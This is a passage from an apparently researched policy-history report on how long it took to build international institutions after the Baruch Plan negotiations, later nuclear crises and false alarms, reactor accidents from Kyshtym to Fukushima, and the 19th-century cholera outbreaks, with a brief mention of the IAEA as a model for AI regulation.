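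Public opinion was no steadier. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent expected other countries to build one soon. In October only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use the bomb. Whether a majority supported "international control" depended on how the pollster defined it. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 sharply reduced support among the public and officials.

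Secrecy led officials to underestimate the harm of failing to agree on international control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb programme, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Several leading scientists said it would need only a few, but Groves could answer that they had not seen the secret evidence. Officials who expected a long monopoly had little reason to give up much for an agreement. The military also knew little about the American arsenal. One war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

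The quick success at home also hindered international control. The scientists spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian control of the American programme, which left them less time to examine the international plan. The dispute pushed conservatives who sided with the Army on the domestic law towards its view of international control. Wu adds that the act's restrictions on information may have made other countries doubt that the United States meant to share its knowledge.

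The fear of nuclear war also led some people to call for war, or the threat of it, rather than treaties. Several American generals and columnists argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. The crisis of the late 1940s could therefore have opened the way for preventive war as well as for treaties, although people who model policy windows tend to assume that the opening will be for the reform they have in mind.

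### Was agreement ever possible?

Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes were each probably enough to make international control fail. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs while war with the Soviet Union remained possible. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet targets. Better diplomacy would not have removed these obstacles. Only unlikely changes might have, such as Stalin dying in 1945 or the Soviet Union being content as the junior power.

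Soviet evidence supports them. The Department of Energy reports that in October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told an aide to Baruch that his government wanted to pursue its policies without "any interference or control from the outside". Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. In 1948 he wrote that Soviet refusal was an essential part of why the plan failed, but that Americans still had to ask why they had failed at something so important to them. He thought they should have approached the Soviet leaders directly instead of relying on UN committees. Wu also criticises the American side for trusting too much in a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet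 needs.

The Department of Energy writes that neither side showed any inclination to change its position in the last six months of 1946. Stalin's correspondence with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggests that the Soviet position did shift slightly. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country's position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces these cables, warns against reading too much into them. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its nuclear monopoly, and offering an alternative that looked reasonable helped him do so.

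In June 1947 the Soviet Union went further and proposed periodic inspections of nuclear plants that would remain under national control. The United States and its allies considered this far too weak, but the proposal was closer than the Baruch Plan to the inspections that states accepted two decades later.

International ownership of the nuclear industry was almost certainly out of reach. An inspectorate for declared plants is harder to rule out, because nobody tested whether Stalin would have accepted one on terms the Americans could also accept. But it would hardly have prevented the arms race, since the Soviet bomb programme was already nearly two years old and nobody was going to declare it. At best, the world would have had something like the IAEA ten years sooner. These judgements also rest on a single case, and, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, historians know its American side much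 better than its Soviet side.

### A weaker agency, twelve years later

Sam Altman of OpenAI has cited the IAEA as a precedent for regulating AI. Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* that it took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority, and that several people involved in early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading. The IAEA's history is sometimes told as if Hiroshima shocked world leaders into creating it, and she calls a similar story about the spread of nuclear weapons too simple.

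Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, the United States tested a hydrogen device a few weeks later, and the Soviet Union followed with a thermonuclear test in August 1953. Keeping nuclear knowledge secret offered less and less protection. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN a programme that became known as Atoms for Peace. Countries with nuclear material would give some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for power, medicine and farming.

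Each side had something to gain from the programme. The United States could lead a new industry and set its rules. Röhrlich adds that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw public attention away from weapons. Countries without the technology would get help acquiring it. The Soviet Union was sceptical at first, and Summerscales writes that it officially rejected the programme as propaganda. It later joined the negotiations over the agency, where it saw a chance to gain political influence and scientific contacts, and to keep the Americans from dominating civil nuclear energy. It also sided with India and other developing countries that objected to strict safeguards.

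To reach agreement, the negotiators dropped nearly everything that had made the 1946 plans strong. The agency would not own uranium mines, and prospectors had by then found so much uranium that controlling the mines was no longer practical. It would have no monopoly on dangerous plants and no way to punish violators over a great power's veto, and no state had to disarm. Its inspectors would check only the projects it assisted and whatever else states chose to place under its safeguards, so they could not inspect the American and Soviet weapons programmes. Röhrlich argues that states generally adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

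States adopted the agency's statute in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, nearly twelve years after Hiroshima but only three years and eight months after Eisenhower's speech. The 1946 plan had failed by 1949, and the agency came from a new bargain made when there were three nuclear powers, so the twelve years were not spent working on a single project.

### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

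The agreements that followed were narrower, and their lags vary widely.

| Trigger | Institution | Adopted | In force or working | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, ended 28 October 1962 | Hotline | 20 June 1963 (8 months) | 30 August 1963 (10 months) | American proposal of April 1962 |
| Cuban missile crisis | Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 (9 months) | 10 October 1963 (11 months) | Talks since 1958, draft treaty of August 1962 |
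| China's first test, 16 October 1964 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 (3.7 years) | 5 March 1970 (5.4 years) | Irish proposal of 1958, UN resolution of 1961 |
| India's first test, 18 May 1974 | Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | September 1977 (3.3 years) | Early 1978 (3.7 years) | Committee of suppliers since 1971 |
| Iraq's hidden programme, found in mid-1991 | Additional Protocol | 15 May 1997 (5.9 years) | December 1997 in the first country (6.4 years) | Little |
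| Attempted coup in Moscow, 19 August 1991 | Nunn-Lugar programme | 12 December 1991 (4 months) | Agreement with Russia, June 1992 (10 months) | Nothing specific |

The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles on the island, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. Their leaders found it very hard to communicate with each other. One long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving his urgent cables to a telegraph company's bicycle messenger without knowing whether he would ride straight back.

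The hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, was working ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans had included a link of this kind in a disarmament proposal six months before the crisis, but the crisis gave both governments personal experience of the problem it was meant to solve. The hotline was also very easy to agree on because it was cheap, needed no inspectors or Senate vote, and required no concessions from either side.

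On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. A worldwide campaign against testing followed, and the three nuclear powers opened formal talks on a test ban in October 1958. The talks stalled over verification. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere but could not reliably tell small underground ones from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

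One way around this was to leave out underground tests. The United States and Britain had submitted a draft of such a treaty on 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow agreed on a very similar treaty in ten days.

The crisis therefore can't explain what the treaty contains. It may explain why Khrushchev accepted in 1963 what he had refused the year before, and most accounts give it a good deal of credit. But by then the Soviet Union had also finished a huge series of atmospheric tests, and its quarrel with China, which wanted its own bomb, had become open. The treaty came more than nine years after the accident in the Pacific, which is the better measure of how long it took to work out an agreement. The nine months after the crisis better measure how long it took to sign one that already existed.

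The compromise let both countries move their testing underground, and they carried out most of their tests after the treaty. Negotiators did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996. Negotiators can reach agreement quickly by setting aside the part of a problem that nobody can verify, but they may take decades to return to it.

### Stopping the spread

The Non-Proliferation Treaty developed over several years rather than in response to a single shock. Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in December 1961. France had tested a bomb by then. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China's test in October 1964 made such forecasts look more plausible and strengthened the case in Washington for a treaty.

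Even so, the treaty took almost four more years. The main obstacle was an American plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several allies, including West Germany. The Soviet Union would not sign anything that gave West Germans a share in nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped the plan, the two countries submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The timing depended more on when they settled this dispute than on when China tested its bomb. This fits Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty required a shared interest between the superpowers.

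The treaty also gave the IAEA, which had started with hardly anything to inspect, a worldwide job. Countries without nuclear weapons had to accept its inspections on all their nuclear material, and in return they were to get access to civil technology. The agency did not have to rewrite its statute, because these obligations came from a separate treaty. This suggests that a weak founding design need not be permanent.

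India, which had never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Summerscales counts India among the countries whose weapons programmes grew out of Atoms for Peace. In 1975, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on what they would export and on what conditions, which was the beginning of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Another committee of suppliers had been working on export rules since 1971, but France did not belong to it because it was outside the treaty. The Indian test made it easier to bring France in. The group's guidelines took more than three years, even though they are not a treaty and no legislature had to ratify them.

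The group then held no general meeting from 1978 until 1991. Its members continued to apply the guidelines, but Pakistan and Iraq were buying equipment for secret programmes during those years, and much of it was not on the lists. This was probably neglect by the definition used here, because the risk grew while the group did not update its rules. In 1992, after the Gulf War, the group added controls on equipment with both civil and military uses.

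Iraq exposed a similar gap in inspections. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and that summer they found a large undeclared uranium enrichment programme, some of it at a research centre they had been visiting for years. The inspectors had mostly followed their rules, which states had written to protect themselves from intrusion.

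The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved on 15 May 1997, allows inspectors to demand more information, visit undeclared places at short notice and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear material. Iraq was a very clear trigger for it, and North Korea strengthened the case in 1993 by refusing an inspection that the agency had requested. But there was no draft ready, and countries with large nuclear industries worried about cost and commercial secrets, so it took nearly six years to agree on a model. The agency then had to conclude the protocol with each country separately, and countries with something to hide can decline. The United States brought its protocol into force only in 2009.

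### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed within three days, and the Soviet Union broke up over the next four months. It had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, including thousands in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were about to become independent countries.

An early proposal in Congress to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid and dismantling weapons failed in November 1991 because voters seemed hostile to foreign aid. Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, then won support for spending up to $400 million to secure and destroy weapons. The bill became law on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union formally ceased to exist. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had no nuclear warheads left.

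This case is hard to reconcile with the view that institutions can be built quickly only from drafts written before the crisis. Researchers at Harvard had been studying the problem that autumn, and their work helped persuade senators, but there seems to have been no such bill before the coup. Olson's account explains the case better. The United States would bear so much of the harm if Soviet weapons went astray that it was worth paying even if no other country did. Congress could decide alone, and the governments receiving the money had every reason to cooperate at first. Russia later needed the money less and objected more to the Americans, and it let the main agreement lapse in 2013.

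### The false alarms

Several other nuclear scares led to few new institutions. On 9 November 1979 a training scenario for a large Soviet missile attack got into the live American warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked satellites and radar directly and found that no missiles were coming. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip twice produced false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be false and told his superiors so.

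No treaty or agency followed directly from any of these alarms. The US Air Force built a separate facility so that staff would no longer test software on the live system. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a centre in each capital for exchanging notices about missile launches and similar events. This was nearly eight years after the first alarm, and the idea came from senators who were worried about accidental war in general.

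Governments built almost nothing in response to the American false alarms, and secrecy does not explain why, because people knew about them. Newspapers reported the 1979 incident almost at once, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent President Jimmy Carter a message about how dangerous it was, and two senators published a report on the false alerts in October 1980. Secrecy does explain the inaction after the 1983 alarm, since the public did not hear about Petrov until the 1990s and so could not campaign about it.

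A better explanation may be that each military could repair its own equipment. During the Cuban crisis the two leaders couldn't communicate quickly, and neither could fix that alone, but the US military could replace a bad chip in Colorado by itself. The alarms were also over in minutes and left no victims or pictures. The timing was poor too, because relations collapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. With so few cases, it is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most.

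Secrecy also limited what leaders could learn from the crises they knew about. On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban crisis, American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The story became widely known only in 2002. The hotline, which governments set up to fix the failure they had noticed, would not have helped the submarine's captain, who could not reach Moscow.

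Even a publicly known danger and a signed agreement can fail to produce a working institution. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. In June 2000, the American and Russian presidents signed an agreement to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warning data. Disputes over tax and liability delayed the centre, relations between the two countries worsened, and it never opened.

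## Reactor accidents: what was built after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear accidents are easier to compare than the weapons crises because the danger was similar. In each of five large accidents between 1957 and 2011, a plant lost control of radioactive material. The responses ranged from three decades of official silence to two treaties in five months.

### Two accidents in 1957

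On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. The plant's town was not on public maps, so the accident was named after nearby Kyshtym. Fallout settled in a strip about 300 kilometres long, and over the next two years the authorities moved some 10,000 people out, mostly without telling them why. The CIA heard about the accident but did not disclose it. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in a British magazine in 1976, but the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989.

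Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, a reactor making plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. The government could not hide this accident, because it had to ban milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. An inquiry reported within the month. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a milder summary, partly because he feared that the full text would discourage the US Congress from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. Parliament passed a licensing act in 1959, and a national inspectorate started work in 1960. The act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, so the new inspectors had no power over the site.

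Concealment clearly helped the Soviet government avoid creating any public institution. But Britain and the Soviet Union also differed in whether newspapers and legislators could criticise the government. Britain was also about to open a series of civil nuclear power stations, so it would probably have needed a licensing law even without the fire.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

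At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, equipment failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve on the reactor opened and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, so the operators believed it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because they thought the system was too full of water. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing marked which ones were important.

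President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), concluded that the radiation would have a negligible effect on physical health. One projection was 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. The financial cost was much more serious, at an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion.

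The commission blamed people and organisations more than equipment. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the reactor's supplier had warned that operators had wrongly turned off emergency cooling in an earlier incident. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had concentrated on large pipe breaks and neglected the small failures that operators must handle themselves. Companies had come to equate safety with following the NRC's long and complicated rules.

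The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more power. The commission also said the industry should set and police its own standards. The industry had already begun to do so, since the commission's report, dated 30 October, refers to the "recently created" Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO was therefore created within seven months of the accident, and it needed no legislation.

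INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. These companies lend it staff and pay dues that cover most of its budget of about $110 million a year. For a full review, 18 to 25 specialists, some from other companies, visit a plant. They watch crews deal with simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and compare the plant with standards that often exceed federal rules. INPO scores the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the results to the company's chief executive in person. A smaller team visits about two years after each full review, and INPO monitors the plant's data in between.

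INPO keeps the reports confidential because it thinks plant staff would otherwise be less frank. Pressure comes from other companies instead. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations. The chairman of one large power company told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his two nuclear units but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

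If a company ignores a problem, INPO can raise it with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. INPO also sends its evaluations to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and the results affect companies' premiums. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, writes that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

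Devanney also explains why competing companies accepted all this. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. That gave each company a reason to care how its competitors ran their plants. But in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor per accident, which was small compared with the cost of losing a plant. Companies probably worried more that a second accident would turn the public against nuclear power and close all their plants. Insurance also mattered because it penalised companies that stayed out. Olson's free-rider problem is much easier to solve when members can withhold something valuable from those who don't contribute.

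INPO's authority also depends on the government regulator, which can make it very expensive for a company to ignore INPO's private criticism. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes one case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting it to change. Early in 1988, with the plant still closed, INPO's president wrote a damning letter to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

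American plants have become much more reliable since 1979, and INPO claims some of the credit. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because INPO's evaluations are secret and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period.

### The drafts that Three Mile Island left behind

Three Mile Island led to much less internationally. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to have a convention prepared on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), governments recognised the benefits of a treaty but expected negotiations to take a long time. The IAEA had abandoned a draft agreement on assistance in the 1960s. This time it decided to write advisory guidelines first, which negotiators could later turn into a treaty.

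Three Mile Island led to the guidelines of 1984 and 1985, which served as drafts for the binding rules that states adopted in response to Chernobyl. In 1983, the IAEA also began sending teams, at the host government's request, to review how plants were run.

### Chernobyl: a quick agreement on the easy parts

The Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and did so only after instruments in Sweden picked up the fallout. It then became surprisingly cooperative. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* recounts that Hans Blix, the agency's head, went to Moscow in early May and became the first non-Soviet person to inspect the site, which he viewed from the air. In August, Soviet experts came to Vienna and spoke freely about most of the faults in the reactor's design and operation. In September, 94 government delegations adopted the conventions on notification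 and assistance by consensus, and 50 countries signed them at once.

The Soviet Union gained a good deal by agreeing to the conventions and gave up little. *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that West European governments put their losses, mainly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international mechanism existed for determining liability. The conventions did not create one, so the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had called for an international safety regime, could use them to answer the charge of secrecy without paying anyone. The same conference declared that nuclear power would remain an important source of energy, which suited every country that had reactors.

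The conventions left out most of the difficult issues. A state must report an accident only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. The Netherlands proposed that states also report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference referred such proposals to the agency's board. The head of the Soviet delegation said officials had delayed reporting Chernobyl in April because they did not realise the fallout would leave the country. If that was true, the new convention might not have made them report any sooner.

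The duty to report covers military reactors but not nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers separately promised to disclose weapons accidents that threatened their neighbours. A country can also ask others to keep its information confidential. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

Chatham House says the disaster forced through conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, but the joint history by the two nuclear agencies attributes the earlier delay to how long negotiations were expected to take. Both explanations may be partly right.

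Demand for the IAEA's voluntary plant reviews rose after the accident and then fell. Blix hoped to increase them from three a year to 20 by 1988. Fischer counts six in 1986, rising to 11 in 1989, then five to seven a year from 1990 to 1995. The drop may reflect fading attention, but the agency was also starting other kinds of missions. Between 1989 and mid-1995 it sent 99 teams to check the engineering of plants, most of them to look at earthquake risks in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

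### Weaker enforcement for the rest of the world

In 1989 the world's nuclear operators met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which carries out peer reviews much like INPO's. INPO runs one of its four regional centres. WANO's reviews were voluntary at first, and its reports are confidential, like INPO's. But WANO lacks the two things that made INPO's inspections hard to ignore, because no worldwide regulator can close a plant and no single insurer covers all of WANO's members.

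Governments took longer to agree on a reactor safety treaty. In 1986 Blix said that the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum standards, but states regarded reactor safety as a national responsibility. *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that more than 70 of the IAEA's 112 members had adopted the Chernobyl conventions, but that older Soviet-designed plants still had serious safety problems. The end of the Cold War made these plants an urgent concern for Western Europe, and states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It entered into force in October 1996.

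The convention requires each member to have a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and to review the safety of its existing plants. A country that can't bring a plant up to standard should close it as soon as practically possible, but may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when setting the date. Members normally report to one another every three years and answer questions. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. Lawyers call it an "incentive convention" because it relies on states wanting to look competent to their peers.

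The safety convention had set out a general duty, but the European Union had more leverage over some of the plants that worried it because the host governments badly wanted to join. It made closing old Soviet-designed reactors a condition of membership for Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria. Lithuania shut its two Chernobyl-type reactors in 2004 and 2009.

### Fukushima: a grave accident and a declaration

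On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. About 160,000 people fled. An early Japanese estimate, reported in Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*, put the radioactive release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's.

National governments made major changes after Fukushima. In September 2012, 18 months after the accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent one. It also required existing plants to meet new standards before restarting. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power, and many other countries tested how their plants would cope with extreme events. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an industry body, began reviewing plants every four years instead of every six.

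The international response to Fukushima was quick but voluntary. In June 2011 the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, suggested reviewing one reactor in ten, chosen at random, over three years. The action plan that IAEA members endorsed in September, six months after the accident, only encouraged countries to invite reviewers.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required countries to design and build plants so as to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination outside the site. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants" to find and make improvements. The convention's members agreed to hold a conference on the proposal, and an informal group met eight times to prepare.

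The cost of upgrading old plants was a large part of the problem. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*. The European Union already had its own rules on upgrading, but American and Russian officials said that imposing them everywhere would be divisive. One European diplomat, quoted in elEconomista's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, said that opponents saw the proposal as a matter of national sovereignty. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, said in Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015) that some countries would have found it very hard to ratify an amended convention. He did not name them, but ratification in the United States would have required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

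The convention allows members to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus, but they chose to proceed by consensus, which in effect gave every country a veto. The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, argued that a split would leave two sets of rules in force. On 9 February 2015 the conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration, which is not binding. It sets similar goals for new plants but asks only for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to existing ones. Wanner told the press that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved", but in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a notice from his own agency, ENSI, he called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide.

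The declaration is at least still in use. Members promised to cover it in their national reports, and the 2026 American report does.

Fukushima produced little new law, despite its severity, for several reasons. The treaties that followed Chernobyl already covered reporting, assistance and general safety duties, so the main thing left to negotiate was expensive work on old plants. Most of the fallout blew over the Pacific, and no foreign government had losses like those of Western Europe in 1986. Governments elsewhere could also assume that their own reactors were not exposed to tsunamis. Finally, there was no agreed draft. Switzerland did not propose its text until 33 months after the accident, by which time many countries had made national changes and could argue that they had already dealt with the problem.

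### Comparing the five accidents

| Accident | Did the public know? | Serious harm abroad? | Was a draft ready? | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | No | No | No | No public institution |
| Windscale, 1957 | Yes, though not the full findings | No | No | British inspectorate (2 to 3 years) |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | No | INPO (7 months), IAEA guidelines (5 to 6 years) |
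| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, after nearly three days | Yes | For reporting and assistance | Two conventions (5 months), WANO (3 years), safety convention (8 years) |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Little | No | IAEA action plan (6 months), Japanese regulator (18 months), Vienna Declaration (4 years) |

Each of the four accidents that the public knew about led to some new institution. Chernobyl was the only one that did serious harm abroad and the only one that led to new treaties. This fits the idea that countries make international law when they suffer from one another's accidents, but it is a single case. Chernobyl was also the only accident for which negotiators had drafts ready, so comparing it with the others can't show whether the harm abroad or the drafts mattered more.

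Comparing the agreements that followed Chernobyl is more useful. They all followed the same accident, so its visibility and the harm it did abroad can't explain why some took much longer than others. States adopted the conventions on reporting and assistance in five months, and in 1988 they adopted a protocol linking the two existing treaties on liability for nuclear damage. The safety convention took eight years. A revision of the IAEA's liability treaty that raised compensation took more than eleven years and was adopted in 1997.

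Having a draft ready explains some of the differences in speed. The guidelines gave negotiators a starting point on reporting and assistance, but negotiators had nothing comparable on safety. Yet improving the liability treaty took longest, even though a complete text had existed since 1963, probably because the changes could cost governments and companies a lot of money. In 2006, the joint history by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA still left open whether most countries would settle on any one of the competing liability conventions. A draft seems to help most when its obligations cost little. Experts may also find it easier to finish drafts of such agreements, which would make preparation look more important than it is.

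The accidents are not independent trials either. Three Mile Island led to the guidelines that negotiators used after Chernobyl, and the treaties that followed Chernobyl left less to agree on after Fukushima. If Fukushima had come first, it might have led to a reporting convention. Politics also changed between the accidents. In 1986 Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. An earlier Soviet leader might have kept Chernobyl secret, much as the government had done with Kyshtym, at least until foreign instruments detected the radiation.

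## Epidemics from cholera to Ebola: slow treaties and sudden reforms

Governments have hidden epidemics as well as reactor accidents. They have an extra reason to hide epidemics, because a country that reports an outbreak can expect others to turn away its ships, travellers and food. Negotiators of health treaties have therefore tried both to get countries to report outbreaks and to keep other countries from overreacting when they do.

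The number of deaths is a poor predictor of what governments did next. Time to adoption in the table is measured from the first international alarm about each outbreak.

| Outbreak | Deaths | Main international results | Time to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera in Europe, from about 1830 | Hundreds of thousands in the first wave | Sanitary convention of 1892 | About 60 years |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 40 to 50 million | Nothing specific to influenza for decades | – |
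| Typhus in Poland, 1916–23 | More than 130,000 | League of Nations Epidemic Commission, then Health Organisation | 1 year, then 4 years |
| Influenza, 1957 and 1968 | Roughly a million or more each | Very little | – |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Nearly 800 | International Health Regulations of 2005 | 27 months |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | About 280,000 | Agreement on sharing flu viruses and vaccines | 25 months |
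| Ebola in West Africa, 2013–16 | 11,310 | WHO contingency fund, WHO emergencies programme, CEPI | 14, 26 and 34 months |

### Cholera and the ports

Cholera first spread through Europe in the early 1830s and kept coming back. Each port had its own quarantine rules, and some held ships for weeks. In 1838 France proposed a congress to agree on common rules for the Mediterranean. According to *Correspondence Respecting the Quarantine Laws. Presented to Parliament*, an 1846 summary, Britain accepted at once. Austria accepted in principle but then raised difficulties, and the proposal lapsed. When Britain revived the idea in 1843, Austria said a conference would be premature until doctors had answered a list of questions.

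The first International Sanitary Conference opened in Paris in July 1851. Each government sent a diplomat and a doctor, and they met for six months. Only three governments ratified the resulting convention, and two of those later withdrew. The first convention to take lasting effect came in 1892.

Trade was both the reason for the talks and the main obstacle to agreement. Fidler explains in *The globalization of public health* that merchants bore the cost of quarantine and pressed their governments to act together. But Britain, which had the largest merchant fleet, opposed any rules that might hinder its trade. *Adrien Proust*, an article about a French doctor who attended the conferences from 1874, recounts that in 1851 Britain and Austria called quarantine useless against cholera. They argued that the disease spread through the general atmosphere and struck only people who were already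 poor and ill.

The London doctor John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in 1854 to a single water pump, but most authorities remained unconvinced. The argument continued even after Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1883–84. At the Rome conference of 1885, where Koch was a German delegate, the British rejected any suggestion that ships might carry cholera from India to Europe. They also blocked "theoretical discussions on the aetiology of cholera", meaning its cause. By then British ships made up most of the traffic through the Suez Canal, so British doubts about the science were at least partly self-interested.

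Germ theory eventually helped because it offered measures that disrupted trade less than quarantine did. *The past and present of pandemic management* describes how delegates at the 1892 Venice conference turned to bacteriological tests, steam disinfection and medical inspection, which allowed officials to let a healthy ship pass instead of detaining it. The Italian delegate wanted a system with "the least possible interference with the freedom of communication and commerce". The convention was also narrow, covering only one disease and only westbound ships using the Suez Canal. Seventy years later, the negotiators of the Partial Test Ban Treaty similarly narrowed their agreement by leaving out underground tests.

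Later conventions came much faster. States now had a forum and a model text, and their main quarrel was over. Cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg in the late summer and autumn of 1892, and states signed a second convention in Dresden the following April. In 1896, during a plague epidemic in Bombay, two sailors from the city died of plague on a ship in London. *The Third Plague Pandemic in Europe* counts their deaths among the events that led officials to call a plague conference in February 1897, which produced a convention within weeks.

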